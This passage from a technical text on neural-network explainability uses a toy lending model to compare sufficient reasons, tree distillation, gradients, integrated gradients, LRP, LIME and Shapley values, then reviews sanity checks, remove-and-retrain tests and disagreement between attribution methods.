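However, the model can't represent interactions between features, such as savings that count only with a guarantor. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) proves that allowing interactions among even a fixed, small number of features makes the smallest reason as hard to find as in a general network. It also shows that the fast method still works if the interacting features form small, separate groups.

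On a public dataset of German credit applicants, the reasons from their method contained 31% of the features on average and took about three and a half minutes to compute. Dropping features one by one from the same model took 51 minutes and left 66% of the features. No single feature could be dropped from those longer reasons, but they were about twice as long as necessary. These guarantees again cover only limited changes to the other features.

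Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, go further and train the network to output a reason together with its prediction. A second set of outputs marks the features that belong to the reason. During training, the network processes each case again with the marked features unchanged and the others altered. The training penalises wrong predictions, changes of prediction on the altered case, and long reasons:

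total loss = prediction loss + λ × faithfulness loss + ξ × size loss

The numbers λ and ξ set the weights of the last two. Producing a reason then takes a fraction of a second, but the reason is not guaranteed to be sufficient. The researchers tested sufficiency by searching for small changes to the unmarked pixels that would alter the prediction.

| Images | Average size of the reason | Reasons that passed the test | Change in accuracy |
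|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.4% of the image | 99.3% | +0.15 points |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 13.0% | 90.4% | −1.96 points |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.5% | 80.9% | −4.7 points |

On ImageNet, nearly one in five reasons failed the test. Those that passed are still unproven, because a search can miss a change that exists.

The short reasons for digits also need caution. In another version of the experiment, the researchers replaced the unmarked pixels with random values. The network then needed only 0.65% of the image to repeat its prediction 99% of the time. That is about five pixels, too few for a person to recognise a digit. The training may have produced a network that uses certain pixels as signals, in which case the reasons are true of that network but reveal little about how an ordinary one recognises digits.

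### Turning a network into an exact tree

One could also try to convert the whole network into a tree. This is always possible for ReLU networks, because the inputs that activate the same neurons form a region, and within each region the network reduces to one weighted sum of the inputs.

The tree tests whether each neuron's weighted sum is positive, one neuron at a time. For neurons in later layers, the earlier results determine which weighted sum of the original inputs to test. Each leaf holds the formula for its region. The lending network computes relu(s − 4) − relu(s − 5), where s is the applicant's points, so its tree has two tests, s > 4 and s > 5.

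| Answers | Formula at the leaf | Applicants |
|---|---|---|
| s is not above 4 | 0 | C, D |
| s is above 4 but not above 5 | s − 4 | B |
| s is above 5 | 1 | A |

A network with n neurons can give a tree with up to 2ⁿ leaves. Here two neurons give three leaves instead of four, because nobody can have more than 5 points without having more than 4. The number of inputs also limits the number of leaves. A single layer of 100 neurons gives at most 5,051 leaves with two inputs, but can give 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, with 100 or more inputs.

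In *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (2022), Aytekin used this kind of construction to argue that any neural network is equivalent to a decision tree. This is mathematically correct for networks made of linear pieces. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025), Monke, Fresz and colleagues point out gaps in earlier work on such conversions, for example in the treatment of biases, and extend the conversion to convolutional and recurrent networks. But they can only approximate networks with smooth activation functions, and a close approximation needs so many linear pieces that the tree becomes impractical.

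As a claim about explainability, Aytekin's title is misleading. The questions in an ordinary tree are readable because each tests one named feature. "Is s above 4?" tests all four facts at once, so a reader who wants to know why A got the loan has to work out which facts bring the total above 4. A also has to answer "Is s above 5?", which is unnecessary because everyone with more than 4 points gets the loan.

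Reading only one path of the tree doesn't help with a larger network either. For a network that reads handwritten digits with two layers of 50 neurons, the path for one image has 100 questions, each with a weight for all 784 pixels. That is 78,400 weights, compared with about 42,000 in the original network.

Monke and colleagues accept that their trees may be too complex to understand, and use them instead to calculate how important each feature is. They call the results "ground truth" because the tree matches the network exactly, though they acknowledge that people can define importance in different ways. The definition matters in the lending network, where the formula at A's leaf is 1. None of the four facts has any weight in that formula, yet A would lose the loan without the clean record.

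Converting a tree into an equivalent network takes little computation. *Editable XAI* (2026) describes a method that uses a pair of neurons for each question and further neurons to combine the answers along a path. The network is therefore small when the tree is small, whereas the tree extracted from a small network can be enormous.

### Training a tree to imitate a network

If the exact tree is unreadable, developers can settle for one that usually gives the same output. This is called distillation, and the standard measure of success is fidelity:

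fidelity = cases where the tree and the network agree ÷ all test cases

TREPAN, an early method developed by Craven and Shavlik in the 1990s, uses the network to label extra cases for training the tree. Ordinary training runs short of data deep in a tree, where few cases are left. Because a network can label any number of cases, TREPAN generates more for those branches and uses the network's outputs as the answers.

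In *Distilling a Neural Network into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) trained trees in which each node uses a weighted sum of all the pixels to set the probability of taking each branch. On handwritten digits, their tree was 94.5% accurate when trained on the correct labels and 96.8% when trained on a network's outputs. The network was 99.2% accurate, so it and the better tree must have disagreed on at least about 2.4% of the digits.

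Neural-backed decision trees, which Wan and colleagues introduced in 2020, replace only the network's final layer with a tree. The tree can show that the model classified a picture first as "animal" and then as "dog", but each decision in the tree depends on the outputs of the earlier layers, which remain as hard to interpret as before.

Trees with ordinary questions often have to give up more fidelity. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a tree to imitate a network that chooses how to reconfigure a power grid. The tree has 100 leaves and matched the network's top choice in 78.3% of test situations. Agreement with the network's top three choices was 99.9%, so most mismatches seem to involve options that the network also ranked highly. A forest of 100 trees, with 190,628 nodes, matched the top choice only 63.3% of the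 time. The researchers suspect this was due to random variation in the training labels, which they drew from the network's probabilities instead of always using its top choice.

*Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) limits its final tree to five of 156 available features for each question. This deliberately lowers fidelity by removing many small corrections, but it ensures that the features displayed are exactly the ones the tree uses.

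Other distilled trees are meant mainly for programs to check. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) describes trees with about 1,800 questions at a depth of 15 and 4,200 at a depth of 20. The paper describes the features that the trees test most often as an audit trail. These features give an overview, but the trees are too large for a person to read in full.

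Most of these methods use only the network's outputs, but one that Boix-Adsera published in 2024 also uses its internal activity. According to *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), it probes the network for paths that are likely to belong to the "true" tree and then joins them. This makes sense if the network has learned something like a small tree, which is far from certain for images or text.

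### What a fidelity figure can hide

The pruned version of the toy tree approves everyone with a clean record and a steady income and refuses everyone else. It agrees with the lending network on fifteen of the sixteen possible applicants, a fidelity of 94%. The exception is B, whom the network approves and the tree refuses.

A developer could choose not to use the tree for such cases. *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) does something similar with a tree that learns from a language model's answers. The system uses a rule only after the language model has confirmed it in more than one episode. If the model's answers keep contradicting a path in the tree, the system sends the cases that follow that path to the model instead.

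But the tree's reason for a decision can be wrong even when the tree predicts the network's decision correctly. Applicant C has a clean record and a guarantor but, on paper, neither savings nor a steady income, and both models refuse the loan. The lack of a steady income is a sufficient reason for refusal in the pruned tree but not in the network, which approves B, who has no steady income either.

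The same thing could happen in the mortgage case. If the address changed the network's decision for only 2% of applicants, a tree could leave out the address and still have 98% fidelity. An auditor who finds no question about addresses in the tree would still have to change the addresses and run the applications through the network itself.

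## Methods that attribute an output to the input features

Finding exact reasons for a large network's outputs often takes too much computation, so most practical tools produce attributions instead. An attribution method gives each input feature a number that measures how much it contributed to one output. These numbers are post hoc explanations, and each method defines "contributed" differently.

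The lending network, relu(s − 4) − relu(s − 5) with s = 3N + 2I + S + G, is small enough to compare the methods by hand. Applicant A has all four advantages (a clean record, a steady income, savings and a guarantor), so A gets 7 points and an output of 1. Several methods need a baseline, which is another input to compare A with. Unless stated otherwise, the baseline is applicant D, who has none of the advantages and gets an output of 0.

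### Gradients

The simplest method measures how the output f would respond to a tiny change in each input xᵢ. This is the slope ∂f/∂xᵢ, and the list of all the slopes is the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used gradients to draw saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the score of a class such as "dog". After running the network on an image, they use backpropagation, the procedure that computes slopes during training, to compute the slope of the class score for every pixel. The map shows the absolute value of each pixel's slope. In a colour image, each pixel has a slope for each colour channel, and the map shows the largest absolute value.

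This takes a single backward pass through the network, so it needs little more computation than the prediction itself. The user mainly has to choose which output to explain. Simonyan and colleagues used the raw class score rather than the probability, because a pixel can raise the probability of "dog" by lowering the scores of the other classes.

For applicant A the gradient is 0 for every input. A small change in an input changes both neurons by the same amount, and the output step subtracts one from the other:

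- N: 3 − 3 = 0
- I: 2 − 2 = 0
- S: 1 − 1 = 0
- G: 1 − 1 = 0

The output is saturated, meaning A has so many points that a few more or fewer do not change it. The gradient therefore does not show that A needs the clean record. A common variant, input × gradient, multiplies each slope by the input's value, which still gives 0 here.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, get around saturation by collecting the slopes along the whole straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

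IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The result divides the difference between the two outputs among the features. On the line from D to A, all four inputs rise together from 0 to 1, so at the fraction α of the way there are 7α points. The output stays at 0 up to 4 points, rises to 1 between 4 and 5 points, and then stays at 1. The rise takes up one seventh of the line, from α = 4/7 to α = 5/7. On that stretch the slopes are 3, 2, 1 and 1, and everywhere else they are 0. So

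- N: 1 × 3 × 1/7 = 3/7
- I: 1 × 2 × 1/7 = 2/7
- S: 1 × 1 × 1/7 = 1/7
- G: 1 × 1 × 1/7 = 1/7

and the total is 1.

For a real network, a program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough, although they used up to 1,000 for a translation network. They advise checking that the attributions add up to the difference in output, and adding points if they don't. For A, two points (α = 1/2 and 1) give a total of 0 because neither falls on the rise. Three points give 2.33, and a hundred give 0.98.

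The user has to choose the baseline as well as the number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an input that carries no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image.

Oddly, the line from D to A runs through applicants who can't exist, such as somebody with half a clean record. If the lender changed the points to 5, 3, 2 and 1 and the two thresholds to 7 and 8, all sixteen possible applicants would get the same decision as before. But the integrated gradients for A would become 5/11, 3/11, 2/11 and 1/11, so savings would get twice as much attribution as a guarantor, although the two affect the decisions in exactly the same way.

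### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and passes it backwards through the network, one layer at a time, until it reaches the inputs. The amount that reaches an input is its "relevance". The total is supposed to stay the same in every layer. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, divide each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each input contributed to the neuron's weighted sum:

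relevance passed from neuron k to input i = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

Here Rₖ is the relevance of neuron k, aᵢ is the value of input i, and wᵢₖ is the weight from input i to neuron k. An input's relevance is the sum of the relevance it receives from all the neurons it feeds into.

For A, the over-4 neuron contributes 3 to the output and the over-5 neuron contributes −2, so these are their relevances. The next step depends on how the user handles the biases, −4 and −5, which also contribute to the neurons' sums. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints rather than one algorithm, and *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to handle a bias, each of which gives a different explanation for A.

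| Treatment of the biases | N | I | S | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each bias keeps its own share | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The inputs split the bias's share equally | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| The calculation leaves the biases out | 3/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 |

In the first version, the over-4 neuron passes relevance of 3, 2, 1 and 1 to the four facts and −4 to its bias. The over-5 neuron passes −3, −2, −1 and −1 to the facts and 5 to its bias. The facts' shares cancel, so the biases receive all the relevance for the loan. In the last version, both neurons divide their relevance in the ratio 3:2:1:1, which happens to match the integrated gradients.

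Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different answers for two networks that compute the same function. They use these two:

- relu(relu(x₁) − 1 − relu(x₂))
- relu(relu(x₁ − 1) − relu(x₂))

The two networks' outputs are equal for every input. But for x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, LRP without biases gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for the upper network and 2 and −1 for the lower one. This is a fault if the attributions should describe only the function, but less clearly so if they should show how a particular network computed its output, since the two networks subtract the constant 1 at different stages.

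The original LRP rule covers weighted sums. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also multiply computed numbers by one another in attention, the step in which each token takes in information from other tokens. AttnLRP adds rules for such operations. For instance, when two computed numbers are multiplied, each gets half of the product's relevance, because the product would be zero if either number were zero. An attribution takes about as much computation as one backward pass, whereas removing the tokens one at a time takes a separate run for each token. Achtibat and colleagues also report that AttnLRP did better than integrated gradients in their tests of faithfulness.

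*Revisiting LRP* (2025) points out that earlier versions of LRP for transformers lost some of the relevance because they ignored positional encoding, which represents the order of the tokens. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the record of basic operations that training software already keeps, so developers don't need to write a new version for every network design.

### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs only the model's outputs, so it works for any model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fit a simple model g to the behaviour of the original model f around one case x. The simple model is usually a weighted sum, and its weights are the attributions. The program looks for the g that minimises

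Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where the sum runs over altered versions z of the case, π(z) is larger for versions closer to the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity.

First the user divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image. The program then switches off random parts, runs the model on each altered version and fits a weighted sum to the results. With 5,000 versions, this took under three seconds on a laptop for a random forest of 1,000 trees and about ten minutes for an image network. These times are from 2016, so the number of runs is more informative.

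The user chooses the parts, what "off" means, how many versions to generate, how many parts the explanation may include, and how quickly π falls with distance. The last of these can change the explanation completely. Suppose the program tries all sixteen combinations of A's facts and counts them equally. Each weight is then the approval rate with the fact minus the approval rate without it:

- N: 5/8 − 0/8 = 5/8
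- I: 4/8 − 1/8 = 3/8
- S: 3/8 − 2/8 = 1/8
- G: 3/8 − 2/8 = 1/8

These add up to 1.25, although the outputs for A and D differ by only 1. If π falls so steeply that only A and the four applicants who lack exactly one of A's advantages count, then N gets 1 and the other facts get 0, because the applicant without a clean record is the only one of the four who is refused.

LIME can still help expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. The explanation for one post gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

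### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint profit among the players who earned it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced a family of methods called SHAP that treats the features as players. To explain A's loan, we start with D and replace D's facts with A's one at a time, in a random order. Each fact gets credit for the change in output when we add it, and its Shapley value is the average credit over all possible orders. As a formula,

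φᵢ = Σ |T|! (M − |T| − 1)! / M! × (v(T with i) − v(T))

where M is the number of features, the sum runs over all sets T that don't contain feature i, and v(T) is the output when the features in T have A's values and the rest have the baseline's.

Four facts have 24 orders. In each of them, exactly one fact turns the refusal into an approval.

| Fact | When it is decisive | Orders | Shapley value |
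|---|---|---|---|
| N | it comes after I, or after both S and G | 14 | 7/12 |
| I | it comes after N and before S or G (or both) | 6 | 1/4 |
| S | it comes after N and G, and before I | 2 | 1/12 |
| G | it comes after N and S, and before I | 2 | 1/12 |

The work of computing the formula directly doubles with each additional feature. With 30 features, there are more than a billion sets.

### Exact values for trees

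For trees, a program can take a shortcut and compute the values leaf by leaf. The toy tree has two approval leaves, one for applicants with a steady income and one for those without. When we turn D into A, we reach the second leaf only if we add N, S and G before I.

Suppose a leaf requires p facts to come from A and q to come from the baseline. Adding one of the p facts takes us into the leaf if it is the last of them to be added and all q baseline facts are still in place. This happens in (p − 1)! q! / (p + q)! of the orders. Replacing one of the q baseline facts takes us out of the leaf in p! (q − 1)! / (p + q)! of the orders, so that fact gets a negative share.

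| Leaf | N | I | S | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean record, steady income | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean record, no steady income, savings, guarantor | 1/12 | −1/4 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Total | 7/12 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

These values are exactly the same as the network's, because the formula uses only the outputs for different applicants, and the tree and the network give every applicant the same output. With a fixed baseline, Shapley values therefore describe the input-output function, not the mechanism that computes it.

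*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced TreeSHAP, the standard algorithm for computing Shapley values for trees. It goes down each tree once, tracking how many feature sets of each size would reach each leaf, instead of going through the sets one by one. For T trees with up to L leaves, a depth of D and M features, this reduces the work from the order of TL2ᴹ to TLD². If an ensemble adds up its trees' outputs, its Shapley values are the sums of the trees' Shapley values. Explaining an XGBoost model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features took 0.08 seconds.

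When a feature is absent, the original TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way, instead of using a single baseline. For the toy tree and its ten training loans, A's values are 0.27 for N, 0.12 for I, 0.04 for S and 0.07 for G, which add up to 0.5, the difference between A's output and the average for the ten loans. These values depend on the tree's structure. The guarantor has a higher value than the savings only because the tree tests savings first. Testing the guarantor first would swap the two values without changing any decision. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, report that Lundberg confirmed to them that the algorithm assumes "the distribution generated by the tree". Other versions of TreeSHAP avoid this problem by using baseline cases.

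TreeSHAP still improves on an older method that follows only the case's own path and credits each feature with the change in average output at its question. On A's path, the average output rises from 0.5 at the root to 0.71 after the question about defaults and to 1 after the question about income. The older method would therefore give N 0.21 and I 0.29, ranking income above the clean record even though A needs the clean record more.

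### Sampling for networks

Networks have no leaves to go through, so programs usually estimate Shapley values from a sample of orders. For each order, the program adds the features one at a time and runs the network after each step. With 100 random orders, the estimate for A's income would typically be off by about 0.04, and halving that error takes four times as many orders. An image of 100 by 100 pixels needs 10,000 runs per order, so users often group pixels into patches.

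Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP usually needs fewer runs for the same accuracy. It fits a weighted sum, as LIME does, but with a particular weight for each set of k features:

(M − 1) / ((number of sets of size k) × k × (M − k))

For A, sets of one or three facts get a weight of 1/4 and sets of two get 1/8. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the fit must be exact for D and A. Lundberg and Lee prove that a fit to all the sets gives exactly the Shapley values. In practice, the program fits a sample of the sets.

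Two other methods save time by using the network's internals. Deep SHAP approximates the contributions by computing them for small components and passing them backwards through the layers. Gradient SHAP picks a random baseline from a set of cases and a random point on the line from that baseline to the input. It multiplies the gradient at that point by the change in each feature, and averages many such results. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) explains that with a single fixed baseline, this only estimates integrated gradients. Despite its name, Gradient SHAP would therefore give A roughly 3/7, not 7/12, for the clean record.

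### What the axioms guarantee

Supporters of integrated gradients and Shapley values defend them with axioms, which are properties that any sensible attribution should have. The main ones are:

- **Completeness** (also "efficiency" or "local accuracy"): the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the output and the baseline's output.
- **Null player** (also "dummy"): a feature that never affects the output gets 0.
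- **Symmetry**: if swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the case and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.
- **Linearity**: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, so are its attributions.

A's integrated gradients and Shapley values both satisfy completeness, but the plain gradient does not, because its values add up to 0. The network with points of 5, 3, 2 and 1 does not break symmetry. Savings and a guarantor are interchangeable for real applicants, but the axiom applies only to features that are also interchangeable for inputs with fractional values, and these two are not.

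Sundararajan and colleagues show that a method integrating gradients along a single path can satisfy all four axioms only if the path is the straight line from the baseline to the input, as in integrated gradients. Shapley values instead average over several paths, and the two methods can disagree sharply. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients give all the credit to the 1, which is the number that limits the output. Shapley values give half to each, because the output stays at 0 until both have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one of these answers is "somewhat subjective".

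Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values satisfy completeness, give missing features an attribution of 0, and are consistent. Consistency means that a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of the other features. Their theorem doesn't list symmetry as a condition, but *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) includes it in its version.

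Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the many ways of defining v make this uniqueness meaningless. That seems right for practical purposes. The theorem determines how to divide the credit once somebody has decided what an absent feature means, but it doesn't help with that decision.

### What a list of numbers leaves out

All the methods explain the same decision about A, on the same network and with the same four facts.

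| Method | N | I | S | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| LRP without biases | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| LIME, all combinations equal | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Shapley values | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

All the methods except the gradient rank the features in the same order. None of the methods shows that the clean record (N) and the steady income (I) are sufficient for the loan, and readers can't work this out from the numbers. The Shapley values of N and I add up to only 0.83, although the two features together bring the output to 1.

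A different lender could award 7/12 of a point for a clean record, 3/12 for a steady income and 1/12 each for savings and a guarantor, and approve anyone with at least 0.9 points. This score would give A the same Shapley values. But an applicant with only a clean record and a steady income would score 0.83 and be refused. Someone who sees only A's attributions cannot tell which lender produced them.

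The lists also don't show that A could lose the steady income and still keep the loan. Attributions summarise many possible changes in one number per feature, so they help find features worth checking but can't replace sufficient reasons or contrastive explanations.

### How the baseline changes the answer

An all-zero baseline depends on arbitrary choices in coding the data. If the lender had recorded "default on record" instead of "no default on record", the all-zero applicant would have a clean record, just like A. The Shapley value of A's record, the most important fact under the original coding, would fall to 0, although neither A nor the decisions had changed. Income would then get 2/3, and savings and a guarantor 1/6 each. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example with gender, in which being male has an attribution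 of 0 if the data code men as 0, and −10 if they code men as 1.

The baseline matters even more for refusals. Applicant C has a clean record and a guarantor but no steady income or savings on paper. If C is compared with D, every attribution is 0, because both were refused and there is no difference to explain. The lender has to compare C with an applicant who got the loan, and can choose which one.

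| C compared with | N | I | S | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (has everything) | 0 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| B (lacks only a steady income) | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| An applicant with only a clean record and a steady income | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Each row is a correct set of Shapley values. Only the first two could lead C to discover that a clerk forgot to enter the savings. A lender that wanted to avoid discussing savings could truthfully report the last row.

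Users can reduce this arbitrariness by averaging over many baselines, called background data. If all sixteen possible applicants serve as the background, A's values are 0.43, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.06. They now add up to 0.69 because the average approval rate in the background is already 5/16. Users must still choose the background, though. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) selects background cases that resemble the one it explains, so that the attributions show what is unusual in that context.

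The user also has to decide whether the replacement values should be consistent with the features that are kept. The marginal approach draws them from the background data without checking this, which can produce unrealistic cases, such as a person with a high income and no job. The conditional approach draws them only from cases that match the kept features, but it can attribute part of the output to a feature that the model never uses if that feature is correlated with one it does use. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model of diabetes that used only three of the ten available features, and the conditional approach also gave nonzero attributions to the other seven.

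In the mortgage case, an auditor could add race to the list of features even though the bank's algorithm doesn't receive it. The marginal approach would give race an attribution of 0, but the conditional approach would probably give it a nonzero one, since race is correlated with address. A nonzero attribution would be a useful warning that refusals may differ by race, but it wouldn't be evidence that the algorithm takes race as an input.

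### Methods in use for tables and images

SHAP is the obvious choice for tabular data, and the boosted-tree libraries XGBoost and LightGBM both include TreeSHAP. Integrated gradients don't work for tree ensembles, because the output of a tree ensemble changes in jumps and so has no useful gradients. For neural networks on tabular data, users can choose a sampling method or a gradient method. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* applies Gradient SHAP to bank forecasts to work out which changed inputs account for the difference between two runs.

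Gradient methods remain standard for images. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) teaches saliency maps and Grad-CAM, which produces a coarser but less noisy picture than a saliency map. Grad-CAM works on a late layer of a convolutional network, where each "channel" is a grid that shows how strongly the network detected some pattern in each part of the image. For each channel, the method computes the slope of the class score with respect to every value in the grid and averages these slopes into one weight. It then adds up the weighted channels and keeps only the positive values, which form the heatmap. The heatmap can't be sharper than the grid of the layer the user chooses.

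Researchers keep developing new forms of integrated gradients, often to make them less dependent on the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets an attribution of 0 because xᵢ − xᵢ′ is 0, even if the object itself is black. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compares three baselines on 500 photographs, using a score based on how inserting and deleting pixels in order of attribution changes the output. Ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.16 with an all-zero image, 0.27 with an average colour and 0.30 with a blurred copy of the photograph. The paper's variant, which follows a different path to the input, scored between 0.31 and 0.35 across the three baselines.

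### Language models

In a language model, the input features are tokens. The network represents each token as a long list of numbers, so a gradient method computes an attribution for every number and then combines them into one per token. Sundararajan and colleagues use a list of zeros as the baseline for each token. No real token has such a list, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small numbers. Occlusion is a simpler method that removes or replaces a token and measures how much the output changes. It requires at least one run of the network per token.

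*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes a tool that offers saliency, integrated gradients and occlusion. AttnLRP has its own software library, LXT (*Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers*), which works with LLaMA and other open models. A newer gradient-based method, *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026), lets users explain the score of one possible next token, the probabilities of all of them, or the model's uncertainty. Researchers also use several of these methods to attribute outputs to a model's internal parts, as in the comparisons in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026).

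Language models add a difficulty that a lending network doesn't have, because each token they write becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose a model reads a mortgage application and writes "The application is refused because of the applicant's credit history". An attribution for the word "history" will probably give a lot of weight to "credit", which the model has just written. That is a reasonable explanation of why "history" came next, but it does little to explain the refusal. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) shows that the same method produces different maps for the same text depending on whether the user wants to explain the next word or the decision.

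A lender who wants to know why the model refused an application should therefore trace the token "refused" back to the application. The explanation also depends on which alternative "refused" is compared with. The attributions could explain why the model wrote "refused" rather than "approved", or why it wrote "refused" rather than "denied", and the applicant's income may have nothing to do with the choice between "refused" and "denied".

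## How well input attributions hold up under test

Researchers have no known correct attributions to compare against, so they test attributions indirectly, for example by damaging the network or removing the features that a method ranked highest.

### Scrambling the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argued that a map explaining what a network has learned should at least change when that learning is destroyed. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared each new map with the original. In another test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise the labels but does no better than guessing on new images. A method that produces the same map for this network and one trained on the correct labels can't be showing how images relate to their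 labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed. This variant of the gradient sets negative values to 0 at each ReLU neuron during the backward pass. Its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training.

Integrated gradients and input × gradient gave mixed results. Randomising the weights in the top layers made the signs of the attributions unrelated to the original ones, but the bird in one photograph was still recognisable in the map. With a black baseline, both methods assign 0 to a black background whatever the weights are. A map of a white digit on black will therefore look like the digit for almost any network, and a viewer can't tell by eye whether the network is trained or has random weights.

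*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the test's outcome depends on the images. Its experiments used pictures with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, with one network trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network, so it passed this version of the test. This shows that the method doesn't always ignore the network. The result is less useful to someone with an ordinary photograph, who has no second network to compare and doesn't know what the right map looks like.

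The original pattern has otherwise held up. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the tested methods that leave backpropagation unmodified respond to scrambled weights. Researchers still run the test on new designs, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). But passing the test shows only that the map depends on the weights, not that it is faithful.

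### Removing the top features and retraining

A more demanding test is to delete the pixels that a method ranks highest and see how much accuracy falls. But a picture with pixels missing looks unlike anything in the training data, so the network may fail because the picture is strange and not because important information is gone. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues addressed this by deleting the pixels from the training images as well and training a new network on what was left, a procedure they called ROAR, for "remove and retrain".

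The photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection, are so redundant that a network trained with 90% of the pixels removed at random was still about 64% accurate, compared with 77% for the full images. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than random selection at finding the pixels that mattered. Only some variants of these methods, which combine the attribution maps of many noisy copies of an image, clearly did better.

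Plain gradients pass the scrambling test but fail this one. The failure is hard to interpret, though, because the retrained network is a different model. Suppose a lender's data contain both annual and monthly income, and the network uses only the annual figure. An attribution method correctly ranks annual income first. When annual income is removed, the new network learns to use monthly income and is just as accurate, so ROAR marks the correct attribution as a failure. In 2022, Rong and colleagues pointed out that the shape of the deleted area can also reveal what was in the picture, and a retrained network can learn to use it. They proposed filling the gaps with values estimated from neighbouring pixels and skipping the retraining.

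### When explanations disagree

Krishna and colleagues asked 25 data scientists in 2022 whether the methods they used gave conflicting explanations, and 84% said this happened in their daily work. The researchers also compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on tables, text and images. The methods often disagreed about which features were most important, in which order, and even whether a feature had raised or lowered the output. When participants in an online study had to decide between conflicting explanations, in 86% of their answers they either relied on a rule of thumb, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

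Disagreement between attribution methods doesn't prove that any of them is wrong, since they define "contributed" differently. But a user who picks a method out of habit also adopts its definition, usually without noticing.

Explanations from the same method can also conflict after the developer retrains the model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that a ranking of correlated features can't be at once faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" means that it puts every pair of features in order. Suppose income and rent rise together, and two equally accurate models exist, one relying mainly on income and the other mainly on rent. A faithful ranking changes between the models, so it isn't stable, while a stable ranking is wrong about one of them. The only other choice is to declare a tie, which makes the ranking incomplete.

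According to the paper, the attributions of two such features in boosted trees differ by a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the features. A correlation of 0.9 gives a ratio of more than 5 to 1, although the formula needs a correction factor to fit real models. The paper's method averages attributions over many models. This gives a stable answer about the data, but a refused applicant needs to know about the one model that made the decision.

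### Models that hide what they use

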